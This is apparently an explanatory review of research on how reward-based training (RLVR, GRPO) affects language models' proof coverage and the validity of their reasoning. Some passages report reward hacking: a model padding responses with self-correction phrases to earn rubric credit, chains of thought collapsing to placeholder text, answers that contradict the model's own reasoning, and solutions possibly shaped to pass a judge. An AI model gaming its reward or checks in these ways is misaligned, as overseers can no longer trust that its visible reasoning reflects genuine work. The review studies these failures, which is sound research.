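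He and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show that, to avoid this and raise pass@512, training has to make rare proofs more likely. Suppose training multiplies the chance of a correct proof by 1.2. For a theorem that the model proves half the time, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 stays at practically 100%. For a theorem that it proves once in 512 attempts, pass@1 hardly changes, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%.

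GRPO mostly failed to make unlikely correct proofs more likely. For 800 training theorems, He and colleagues ranked the sampled proofs by their probability before training, then checked which of the correct ones had become more likely. Training usually raised the probability of correct proofs that were already likely, but almost never that of the least likely ones. GRPO's formula doesn't require this "rank bias", and they suspect it is a side effect of the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model's weights. The same bias appeared in a toy problem with only 128 possible actions.

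### Paying more for unlikely proofs

To counter the bias, He and colleagues changed the reward for a correct proof to

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G,

where G is the number of attempts in the group and the rank is lowest for the most likely attempt. The most likely attempt earns about 0.75 if it is correct, the least likely earns about 1, and a failed attempt still earns nothing. When nearly all the attempts succeed, the average reward is about 0.85, so training makes the most likely proofs less likely even though they are valid.

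This "unlikeliness reward" substantially improved pass@k at large k but slightly lowered it at k = 1 and 2. Making two or three update passes over each batch also helped, apparently because the later passes affected proofs that the first had little effect on, but it slowed training. These runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. On its own, the stronger penalty prevented the drop in pass@k at large k but brought little improvement over the starting model.

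In a larger run with the modified reward, pass@128 on the 200 test theorems was 88.8%, compared with 83.1% for the starting model. DeepSeek's own version, trained from the same starting model with ordinary GRPO, scored 87.5%, so GRPO does not always reduce coverage at 128 attempts. But that version's lead over the starting model shrank from 6.5 points at 32 attempts to 4.4 at 128, and might disappear with more. DeepSeek also did not release its training theorems, which could include some of the 200 test theorems.

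### Fewer kinds of proof

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) reproduced the loss in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, using the same starting model and a similar set of 200 test theorems. The starting model overtook the GRPO model at about k = 16. They also measured how varied the proofs were, using the Shannon entropy of the tactics in 256 attempts at each theorem. The last column of the table gives the number of equally common tactics that would have the same entropy.

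| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Equivalent number of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 17 |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% | 5 |
| GRPO, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 14 |
| GRPO, unlikeliness reward | 67.7% | 86.0% | 8 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 14 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5 |

GRPO lowered the number of theorems proved at least once from 173 to 162. Two related algorithms, RLOO and GPG, lowered it by about as much. Lean accepted a proof for every theorem counted, so the starting model's advantage did not come from right answers with invalid reasoning. A loophole in the checker could in principle let invalid proofs pass, but it would have to account for a net 11 theorems out of 200 to explain the difference.

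The α-DPG rows come from Kruszewski and colleagues' own method. It trains the model toward the starting model's output, with failed proofs removed and valid proofs kept in their original proportions. GRPO's reward doesn't preserve those proportions. If a theorem has two valid proofs, a model that writes one 80% of the time and the other 10% gets the same average reward as one that writes them 89% and 1% of the time. In α-DPG, a low α penalizes the model for giving valid proofs too little probability, while an α near 1 makes training much like ordinary reinforcement learning.

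Neglecting one of two valid proofs does no harm on that theorem, since either would count. But if training makes the same few tactics dominant on every theorem, a hard theorem that needs an uncommon tactic becomes harder to prove, and this is probably where the damage comes from. The results fit this explanation. GRPO made many theorems of medium difficulty easy, but the trained model failed in all 256 attempts to prove others that the starting model had sometimes proved.

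Variety and coverage are only loosely related, though. The unlikeliness reward halved the equivalent number of tactics but lowered pass@256 by only half a point. Unlike in He and colleagues' experiments, it did not raise pass@256 above the starting model's score, perhaps because Kruszewski and colleagues combined it with a much weaker KL penalty. The two-point gain from α-DPG at α = 0.25 is only four theorems, and that setting was the best of many compared on the same test set.

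The formal proof results are therefore good evidence that RLVR can reduce coverage even when there are no lucky guesses to eliminate. The evidence is narrow, because both studies trained the same starting model on theorems from the same collection, Lean Workbook. The results also show that the loss is avoidable, since several of the modified methods improved pass@1 with little or no loss at large k.

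### Provers tested in 2026

Two studies from 2026 stop at 64 attempts, which is too few to test coverage at large k. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested DeepSeek's GRPO-trained prover on the 244 test theorems of miniF2F. The prover proved 42 theorems with 32 attempts and the same number with 64. On almost half of the theorems, all the attempts began with the same tactic.

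Burton then made the prover follow a fixed schedule of 15 openings, such as `simp` or `intro`. This raised the totals to 58 theorems with 32 attempts and 60 with 64. With 16 attempts, the prover solved 38 theorems whether or not Burton reworded the instructions, compared with 55 when it followed the schedule.

Burton attributes the narrowness to reinforcement learning, partly because the pretrained version of the model proved nothing and so had no ability that this training could have removed. But that comparison leaves out the imitation-trained model, which proved 47.1% of the same benchmark with 32 attempts in He and colleagues' tests. Goedel-Prover, which had no reinforcement learning, also proved no more theorems with 32 attempts than with 16. Burton measured 17.2% for the GRPO-trained model, far below He and colleagues' 49.2%, so something in Burton's set-up may have lowered the score,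 and the fixed openings may have partly corrected that.

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, compared two provers before and after GRPO. With rewards only for complete proofs, pass@64 on miniF2F rose by 1.2 points for one prover and 0.2 for the other, and neither improved on ProofNet. They then added a reward for each tactic. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error received a smaller penalty than those from the error onward. The gains on miniF2F grew to 2.5 and 0.6 points, but only one prover improved on ProofNet.

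Rewarding individual tactics also left the first prover's output less random than ordinary GRPO did, even though its pass@64 on miniF2F was higher. A model's output can become less random without the model solving fewer problems, at least within 64 attempts, if the choices it stops making are mostly bad ones.

### Adding randomness back

In mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested whether training lowers a model's coverage only by making its output less random. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which gives less likely tokens a better chance, until its output was about as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly at larger k but stayed below the base model's.

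Random variation in individual tokens may not bring back an approach the model has largely stopped using. Burton's prover, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, opened proof after proof with the same tactic and produced new proofs only when forced to open differently. Lucky answers could also explain part of the remaining gap in Yue and colleagues' experiment, because the scoring checked only final answers.

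## Why rewarding answers might or might not favour valid reasoning

RLVR usually rewards only the final answer, so it can favour valid reasoning only if such reasoning reaches right answers more often than invalid reasoning does. Wen and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about GRPO. The theorem gives a reason to expect valid reasoning to become more common during training, but it does not show that the validity share, the fraction of right answers with valid reasoning, will rise.

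### The theorem

For a single question, let p be the probability that the model writes a valid chain of thought. Let α be the probability that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and β the probability that an invalid chain does. A model can reason correctly and then write down the wrong number, so α can be below 1. Flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer by chance, so β can be above 0.

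A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The average reward is therefore

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The result is the response's advantage, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. A valid chain earns α on average, so its average advantage is (α − μ)/σ. For an invalid chain it is (β − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

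valid chains: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

invalid chains: −p(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, valid chains have a positive average advantage and invalid chains have a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that p rises with each round of training.

They make three assumptions. The first is that α is greater than β, which they attribute to the knowledge and logic a model picks up in pretraining. The second is that the group contains both right and wrong answers, since otherwise σ is zero. The third is that the group is large enough for its average and standard deviation to be close to the true values.

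The assumption about α and β is fairly mild. Wen and colleagues define a valid chain as one that leads to the right answer, so α should be close to 1. The assumption fails only if invalid chains reach the right answer about as often as valid ones, which can happen on a particular question. For example, β would be 1 on the hyperbola problem if every invalid attempt treated the rhombus as a square and then made the same second mistake.

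### A worked example

Suppose p = 0.2, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then μ is 0.32. Because rewards are 0 or 1, σ is √(μ(1 − μ)), or about 0.47. The average advantage is about +1.03 for valid chains and −0.26 for invalid ones, as the theorem predicts, although no individual response receives either value.

| Chain of thought | Answer | Share of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Right | 16% | +1.46 |
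| Valid | Wrong | 4% | −0.69 |
| Invalid | Right | 16% | +1.46 |
| Invalid | Wrong | 64% | −0.69 |

Every response with the right answer gets +1.46, whether its reasoning is valid or invalid. Responses with invalid reasoning have a negative average only because four out of five of them reach a wrong answer. Training discourages those wrong responses, but it encourages correct responses with invalid reasoning exactly as much as those with valid reasoning.

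### If training only reweights responses

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses an idealized version of GRPO with a KL penalty. The analysis omits clipping, which limits the size of each update, and assumes that each round of training fully optimizes its objective. Under these assumptions, a response's new probability is its starting probability times a factor that depends only on whether the answer is right and how often the model currently succeeds.

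Mroueh's result is about right and wrong answers. Applying it to valid reasoning takes a further calculation, which is not part of Wen and colleagues' theorem. In the example, 16% of responses reach the right answer with valid reasoning, and another 16% reach it with flawed reasoning. Training multiplies both percentages by the same factor, so the share of right answers that have valid reasoning stays at 50%.

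| Ratio of right to wrong answers multiplied by | Right answers | p | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 32% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 65% | 35% | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 82% | 42% | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 98% | 49% | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With a KL penalty of strength 1, Mroueh's formula multiplies the ratio by about 8.5 in the first round alone.

The theorem still holds here, since α stays above β and p keeps rising. But p approaches 50%, the starting validity share, rather than 100%. Wen and colleagues expect the gap between α and β to widen as training removes spurious ways of reaching the answer. In this model, the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.04 because the surviving invalid chains are the ones that reach the right answer.

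CoT-Pass@1 would rise from 16% to nearly 50%. A joint metric can therefore rise substantially even if training does not favour right answers with valid reasoning over right answers without it.

### Luck that changes and luck that repeats

A different assumption about luck leads to the opposite result. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied GRPO with a checker that makes random mistakes. They found that the direction of training depends on the rate at which the checker accepts good responses minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If this difference is positive and both rates stay fixed, bad responses eventually disappear, and the mistakes only slow training down. When they added random errors to the reward on Python tasks, accuracy rose if the difference was positive and fell if it was negative.

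An answer check can be seen as an unreliable checker of reasoning that accepts valid reasoning at rate α and flawed reasoning at rate β. If β stayed at 0.2, p would approach 100%. That assumes each flawed argument has a fresh 20% chance of success every time the model uses it. But on a given question, the same flawed argument usually gives the same answer, so some flawed arguments always earn the reward and others never do. Training can then favour the successful ones, which raises β.

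*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and repeatable checking errors on sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final performance. When the checker instead accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, and learning stalled. Here the checker rewarded wrong answers rather than flawed reasoning behind right ones, but the mechanism is the same as in the rise in β.

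The initial error rate did not predict the damage. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results.

### When the most common method wins

The KL penalty also matters. Rad and colleagues model GRPO without it by giving each method of solving a problem its own adjustable score. More common methods have their scores updated more often, so among methods that earn the reward, the one that starts out most common eventually replaces all the others. The validity share then rises to 100% if that method is valid and falls to zero if it is flawed.

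In this version, p can fall at first even though α is greater than β. Suppose that the flawed correct solutions in the worked example all use one method, which accounts for 16% of responses, while each other method accounts for 1%. The flawed method then grows so quickly that it takes probability away from the valid ones. The average advantages still have the signs the theorem states, but concluding that p rises requires a further assumption about how updates change the model. Real language models don't have a separate score for each method, so this calculation shows only what is possible.

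### What could raise the validity share

These calculations each cover one question, but a language model uses the same weights for every question. A valid method is likely to work on many of them, while a lucky shortcut may work on only a few. Treating a rhombus as a square gives the correct answer of 480 on the hyperbola problem, but it fails on a rhombus with diagonals of 6 and 8.

At one extreme, the model must choose a single approach for all questions, either deriving the answer or taking a shortcut. If derivations succeed on 80% of questions and shortcuts on 20%, β cannot rise, because the shortcut keeps failing on the other 80%. Training then favours derivation without limit, as in Rad and colleagues' fixed-rate case. At the other extreme, the model learns each question separately and the validity share stays at 50%. Actual training lies somewhere between these extremes, but the theorem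 does not determine where.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, proved that rewarding answers can produce a general method in a very simple case. The model sees the links of two separate paths in any order and has to name the end of the path that contains a given point. Training led the model to follow the links forward one by one, although wandering back and forth along the path would also reach the end eventually. The method it learned carried over to longer routes. Training worked only if enough examples started near the end of a path, and otherwise the model learned almost nothing. The proof is only indirect evidence about lucky answers, because it covers a one-layer network and the competing method was inefficient rather than invalid.

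A method learned from answer rewards can also fail to carry over to harder problems. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find two inputs that would make a given function produce a given string. On problems like those in training, the model worked backwards from the output in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets, it did so less than half the time and otherwise tried whole strings by brute force. Adding functions with only one possible input for each output to the training set nearly doubled how often the model worked backwards on harder problems and greatly improved its accuracy. The method the model learned therefore depended on the mix of training problems.

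Pang and Wang explain this by how much each step raises the chance of a right answer. On average, a step earns credit equal to that increase, so a step that raises the chance from 20% to 60% earns 0.4. This favours steps that rule out many possibilities at once. The steps don't have to be valid, because a miracle step that states a memorized answer can raise the chance just as much.

### What could lower it

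A shortcut may be easier to learn than valid reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tracked Qwen2.5-3B during training on 40 tasks. The researchers measured how much the model's answer depended on its chain of thought, and whether another model could reach the same answer from that chain, both with and without the question. The first measure fell on 19 tasks and the second on 17.

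On a matrix task, for example, accuracy could improve while the chain of thought shrank to a vague plan. On tasks where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The model could apparently learn these tasks without written reasoning, so the reward did little to keep that reasoning sound. A low score on either measure doesn't prove that a chain is invalid, though a vague plan isn't enough to justify an answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

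In multimodal tasks, *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) similarly found that training on answers alone raised accuracy from 51% to 54% while the reasoning became less reliable.

However, training does not always spread repeatable errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 programming tasks with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes such tests passes them every time. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed a larger set of tests, 48% were genuinely wrong. But these undeserved passes did not become more common over 400 steps, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have selected from errors the model already made rather than taught it to exploit the tests, at least in a small model and a short run.

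### Exceptions that Wen and colleagues give

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not always exceed β. A base model can learn biases or falsehoods in pretraining that happen to lead to right answers, and training can then reinforce them. They suspect that this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions, mixed languages and wrote hard-to-read text. They recommend first fine-tuning a base model on good reasoning if its starting values of α and β are poor. An earlier version of their paper also suggests human feedback or guidance from solutions that the model did not write.

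The earlier version applies the same algebra to long and short chains of thought. If long chains reach the right answer more often, GRPO favours them, which could explain why responses grow longer during training and why models overthink easy problems. The argument works for any property that correlates with right answers, so the theorem does not depend on anything specific to validity. It also applies only to the questions used in training and does not guarantee better reasoning on new ones.

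### Why learning stops

When every answer in a group is right, every reward equals the average and the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is zero. GRPO then has no differences in reward to learn from, even if half of the solutions contain flawed reasoning. DAPO, the GRPO variant used to train the 32B model that Wen and colleagues tested, discards such groups.

DAPO's training used 16 responses per group. At the 98% accuracy in the last row of the idealized model, about 71% of these groups would contain only right answers. In a group with one wrong answer, the 15 right ones would each get an advantage of +0.26, again whether or not their reasoning was valid.

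The remaining flaws can therefore persist unless training on other questions removes them. After 400 steps, most of the training questions that the model had fully learned no longer provided a signal, although the judge approved only about 70% of the solutions with correct answers on the median question. Wen and colleagues concede that answer rewards alone may not be able to correct these flaws.

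## What training does to the share of valid reasoning

Studies of how reasoning changes during RLVR measure its validity, its consistency or its causal role. Reasoning is consistent if it leads to the answer the model gives, and it has a causal role if the model's answer depends on it. The flawed rhombus solution is consistent, because its algebra ends in 480, but it is not valid. Training can improve one property while damaging another, so results that seem to conflict may all be right.

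### Validity during a training run

Wen and colleagues repeated DAPO's training of Qwen2.5-32B and used their 8B judge to assess solutions during training. The run took more than two weeks on 32 processors. Their model reached about 44% on AIME 2024 in single attempts, while the original reached more than 50%.

On the training questions that the model learned fully, the share of valid reasoning rose more slowly than the rate of right answers, and its median reached about 0.7 after 400 steps.

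The researchers also divided the 17,000 training questions into easy ones, which the base model had answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and hard ones. The average validity share rose steadily in both groups. If training only reweighted the existing solutions to each question, each question's share would stay the same. The rise suggests that valid methods carried over from some questions to others. The theorem cannot show this, since it is about single questions.

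Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to write solutions in which this judge finds no errors. The judge did not supply the reward, so training did not directly favour solutions that exploit its mistakes. But the trained model's solutions are much longer than the base model's, and in Taşaltı and colleagues' audit the same judge approved 92% of solutions in which a number had been changed. Some of the rise could therefore come from errors becoming harder to find.

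The improvement also extended to new questions: CoT-Pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose noticeably within the first 20 training steps. Those steps contain 320 gradient updates, 16 per step, although Wen and colleagues describe them as only a few.

### More right answers or better ones

CoT-Pass@1 rises with both accuracy and the validity share. Using gpt-oss-120b as the judge, Wen and colleagues published counts for the original DAPO model that allow the two effects to be separated.

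On AIME 2024, CoT-Pass@1 rose more than fivefold after training, entirely because the model gave more correct answers. The share of all correct answers that had valid reasoning fell from about 64% to 59%. On AIME 2025, that share rose from about 50% to 83%.

The share of correct answers with valid reasoning, when pooled across questions, depends on which questions a model solves. If training adds correct answers mainly on hard questions, where flawed reasoning is more common, the pooled share can fall even if the reasoning improves on every question. Comparing the models on a single question avoids this. On Problem 9 of the 2025 AIME I, which both models answered correctly about equally often, the share rose from zero to 88%.

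### What flawed solutions can teach

Wen and colleagues also assessed solutions by how much a model could learn from them. They collected solutions to DAPO's training questions from four sources: the base model, steps 0 to 20 of training, steps 180 to 200, and the finished DAPO model. For each set, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate the solutions and measured its average accuracy over 32 attempts at each AIME question. They ran the test separately for solutions the judge had approved, for those it had rejected, and for both together.

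The base model learned more from solutions generated later in the training run. The copy trained on the finished model's solutions matched that model's single-attempt accuracy and came close to its pass@K and CoT-Pass@K. The trend was generally the same for rejected solutions, whose chains of thought had identified errors. Wen and colleagues conclude that the overall quality of these flawed solutions had improved during training.

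This is plausible, because a long argument with one slip can still show a sound method, unlike the rhombus solution. The judge may also have rejected some valid solutions. However, the comparison of approved and rejected solutions scored only the fine-tuned models' answers. Those models may have learned habits, such as writing longer solutions, that raise accuracy without making the reasoning valid. Fine-tuning on early and late solutions of equal length would show how much length matters.

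The base model improved a little even when Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on its own solutions, keeping only those with right answers. It then relied less on guessing. They compare this fine-tuning to one round of RLVR on solutions collected in advance.

### Questions on which the reasoning stays poor

An average can hide questions on which the reasoning hardly improves. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH problems and tracked the questions that it initially solved less than 10% of the time. The model improved on 26% of these in all three training runs. On another 30%, which the researchers call unlearnable, its success rate was still below 10% at the end of every run, although it had sometimes earned the reward for a right answer during training.

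GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind right answers on a scale of 0 to 5. Before training, the scores were lower on the unlearnable questions than on the learnable ones. During training, they rose quickly on the learnable questions but stayed low on many of the unlearnable ones, so the gap widened.

One printed solution is to a problem asking for the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The left side is always twice the larger of x + y and z, so neither can exceed 4. The region is therefore a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model instead described the region as a square with sides of 16, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied it by 1/8 for no valid reason, which also gives 32.

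A shortage of right answers does not explain why these questions were hard to train on. Chen and colleagues fixed the mix at one right answer and seven wrong ones for every question, reusing earlier right answers where necessary, and the gap remained. Neither sampling 64 responses at a time nor fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model closed it.

The researchers compared the gradients from right answers to different questions. A gradient is the direction in which training would change the model's weights. The gradients for unlearnable questions had little in common with the rest, so learning to solve other questions would help little with the unlearnable ones. Accidental shortcuts could produce this pattern, since each may work on only one question.

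Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to flawed representations that the model acquired before RLVR. Many of the right answers may instead have been accidents, which would have left training with no repeatable method to reinforce. This simpler explanation would not by itself account for why fine-tuning on correct solutions also failed.

### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

*Prioritizing the Best* measures consistency in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. A judge extracts the conclusion of the model's reasoning and compares it with the stated answer. In one response, the model derives X = −11 in its reasoning but answers 10, which matches the key and earns the full reward.

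Reasoning-consistent accuracy, which the paper calls reliability-conditioned accuracy, is ordinary accuracy minus the share of questions where the answer is right but contradicts the reasoning. On 2,500 questions from five benchmarks, RLVR raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but reasoning-consistent accuracy rose only from 47.3% to 47.4%. The share of questions with right answers that contradicted the reasoning rose from 1.7% to 6.2%.

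The result depends on when training stops. Reasoning-consistent accuracy peaked at 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, and a study that ended there would have reported a clear improvement. The metric then fell until the run ended at step 140.

About 80% of the questions were multiple-choice. In the typical contradiction on these, the reasoning reached one option and the model then chose the letter of another. Some of these apparent contradictions are the judge's mistakes, because the judge reads only text and cannot match letters to options that appear only in an image. But contradictions also became more common on questions without options, where right answers that contradicted the reasoning rose from 0.2% to 3.1% of questions.

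Whether rewarding answers leads to more contradictions depends heavily on the training data. In a separate comparison, the researchers trained the same model on GSM8K, which contains only text. Accuracy on the image benchmarks rose from 49.1% to 52.0%, and the share of questions with right answers but contradictory reasoning fell from 1.9% to 1.2%.

These results don't contradict the rise in validity that Wen and colleagues found. A valid solution must be consistent, so reasoning-consistent accuracy is an upper limit on CoT-Pass@1 if the judge is accurate. Among right answers, the share with consistent reasoning fell from about 97% to 88%. The share with valid reasoning could still have risen within that limit, for example from 60% to 80%, but the study did not measure it.

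### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

The two measures that *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tracks during training have exact definitions. Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) compares how probable the model finds its answer with all of its reasoning and with only the beginning. If the chain of thought has T tokens, let p(k) be the probability of the answer when the model sees only the first k of them. Then

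CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p(k), p(T)) for k from 1 to T,

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero when they are identical. If a model gives its answer a 90% probability from the first token to the last, CIR is zero, and the reasoning has apparently not affected the answer. If the probability stays at 10% until the last few steps and then jumps to 90%, CIR is high.

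Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) tests whether another model can get the answer from the chain of thought alone. The researchers delete the stated answer from the chain and give the rest to GPT-4o mini twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

Neither measure tests validity. A model that has memorized an answer can write a valid proof with a CIR of zero. An invalid chain can also have an SR of 1, because GPT-4o mini is prompted to follow the reasoning exactly. The rhombus solution would probably pass even with 480 deleted, because it contains an equation that gives 480.

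Training Qwen2.5-3B lowered each measure on more than 40% of the 40 tasks, and CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 of them. In an extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's chain of thought on futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, consisted after training of the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

Most of the 40 tasks were puzzles or manipulations of text and grids. The same kind of training on the hardest MATH problems raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Training may preserve written reasoning better in competition mathematics because a small model cannot easily find the answers without it.

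Fine-tuning the model on a few worked examples before RLVR largely prevented the decline. The researchers chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and used reasoning written by o3-mini. The fine-tuning covered only the reasoning, not the answers.

| Examples per task before RLVR | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
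| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Final accuracy was about 30% without examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. Written reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but training on answers alone had produced a less accurate method that didn't use it.

### Rewarding solutions with a rubric

If rewarding only final answers leaves flaws in the reasoning, training can reward the reasoning too. Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems for 200 steps. They rewarded one copy for correct final answers and the other according to the 0-to-10 mark from their rubric scorer, with no separate check of the answer.

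On AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per question, the rubric reward raised Verified Pass@1024 from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from 8 questions to about 19. Ordinary pass@1024 also rose, from 57.9% to 83.9%. Among the questions each model answered correctly at least once, the share with at least one approved solution rose from 46% to 75%.

The kinds of flaw in right-answer solutions also changed.

| Kind of flaw | Answer reward | Rubric reward | Change |
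|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Outcome irrelevance | 67 | 118 | +76% |

The increase in the last row consists of errors that cannot affect the answer. Mang and colleagues attribute it to longer and more detailed solutions, which leave more room for small slips. Their example is the problem that applies a transformation six times. The rubric-trained model proved that applying it twice returns every point to its starting position, which solves the problem. While checking its answer, it then wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). The baseline reversed only two of the six transformations. A strict judge rejects both solutions, although only the baseline's argument is unsound.

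### Rewarding individual steps

A single mark for a whole solution rewards its good and bad steps equally. In Xie and colleagues' method, a judge links each rubric item to one step. Some items add credit for standard reasoning or an exceptional insight, and others deduct it for a known error. The method compares each step's total with the totals for the same step number in other responses to the problem, then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the words in that step.

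For example, if a solution with the right answer has an advantage of +1.5 and its third step scores 2 points below average on the adjusted scale, the words in that step get an advantage of −0.5. Training then discourages the bad step while encouraging the rest of the solution. The comparison is rough, because the third step may serve different purposes in different solutions.

Qwen3-8B averaged 67.3% on six mathematics benchmarks after DAPO training on answers, 69.0% with one rubric score per solution, and 72.5% with step rewards. Xie and colleagues then had a judge check every step of one solution to each AIME 2025 problem.

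| Model | Right answers | Right answers with no wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 of 30 | 4 |
| One rubric score per solution | 12 of 29 | 10 |
| Step rewards | 14 of 30 | 14 |

Xie and colleagues report a rise from 34.5% (10 of 29) to 46.7% (14 of 30), but a difference of four problems could easily be due to chance. The table can't show that training raised the share of right answers with valid reasoning, because all four of the untrained model's right answers already had it. The table includes no model trained on answers alone, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on rewarding the reasoning.

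The study also found that training with rubric rewards made self-correction much more frequent. Before training, responses to AIME 2025 contained an average of 0.9 self-correction phrases. With one rubric score per solution, the average rose to 25.4, and in many responses the model kept rechecking the same steps without finishing. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the model exploiting the reward, since a response can earn rubric credit for visible checking whether or not the check is useful. With step rewards, the average was 14.8.

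### Ranking right answers against each other

*Prioritizing the Best* reports on three ways of adding a reward for reasoning. In the most successful one, gpt-oss-20b reads all the right-answer responses to a question together and ranks them, with ties allowed. A response scores 1 for each response ranked below it and 0.5 for each tie. The method divides this total by the number of other right-answer responses, subtracts the group's average, and adds the result to the reward of 1 for a right answer.

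Suppose all four responses to a question have the right answer, but one has the best reasoning, one has the worst, and the other two tie in between. Their rewards are 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, respectively. With ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from this group, but the ranking gives the responses advantages of about +1.4, −1.4, 0 and 0. Training can therefore continue to favour better reasoning after the model has learned to answer correctly every time.

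| Reward | Accuracy | Reasoning-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Answer and average step score | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Answer and separate score for each response | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9% | 54.7% |

The step scores came from a process reward model. The researchers suspect that this model performed poorly as the solutions became less like those in its training data. Averaging the scores may also have weakened the signal, because an average can hide one bad step.

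Ranking responses did better than scoring them separately with the same judge, and the rewards varied less when the researchers repeated the judging. However, only the ranking prompt included the reference answer, so some of the advantage could come from that answer rather than from comparing responses.

### Whether the evaluation is independent of the reward

As with graders of written proofs, a measured improvement is more convincing if the judge that measured it did not also supply the reward.

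| Study | Source of the reward | Evaluation of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | Small scorer trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks, with Gemini's rubrics | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Xie and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b, with rubrics by GPT-5 | A judge that the researchers call independent |
| *Prioritizing the Best* | gpt-oss-20b | A judge that the paper does not name |
| *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, SR reward | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |
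| The same study, CIR reward | The trained model's own probabilities | The same probabilities, and GPT-4o mini for SR |

Mang and colleagues' evaluation is the least independent of the three that used rubrics or rankings, but it has the best human check. In that check, Gemini missed fewer flaws in the rubric-trained model's solutions than in the baseline's, so bias towards the rubric-trained model is a poor explanation for the difference between the two.

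The level of 62.6% is less certain. Gemini's false approval rate for the rubric-trained model is low, at 1 in 153. But at that rate, if errors were independent, a question with 100 flawed solutions that reach the right answer and no valid ones would still have about a 48% chance of receiving undeserved credit.

*Prioritizing the Best* does not name its judge, but this matters less than it would in a study of validity, because the judge only has to compare two conclusions. That takes much less mathematical skill than finding a gap in a proof. The higher reasoning-consistent accuracy is therefore fairly good evidence of fewer contradictions, but weaker evidence of valid reasoning.

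The fourth study added either SR or CIR to the reward for right answers, and both versions kept accuracy about the same. A model could raise SR by repeating the question in its reasoning, because GPT-4o mini would then no longer need the question separately. The researchers therefore removed paraphrases of the question before measuring SR, and the improvement in SR remained. A model could also raise CIR without reasoning any better, by delaying its commitment to an answer. But the CIR reward raised SR too, and this increase can't come from training the model to suit GPT-4o mini, because the CIR reward doesn't use GPT-4o mini.
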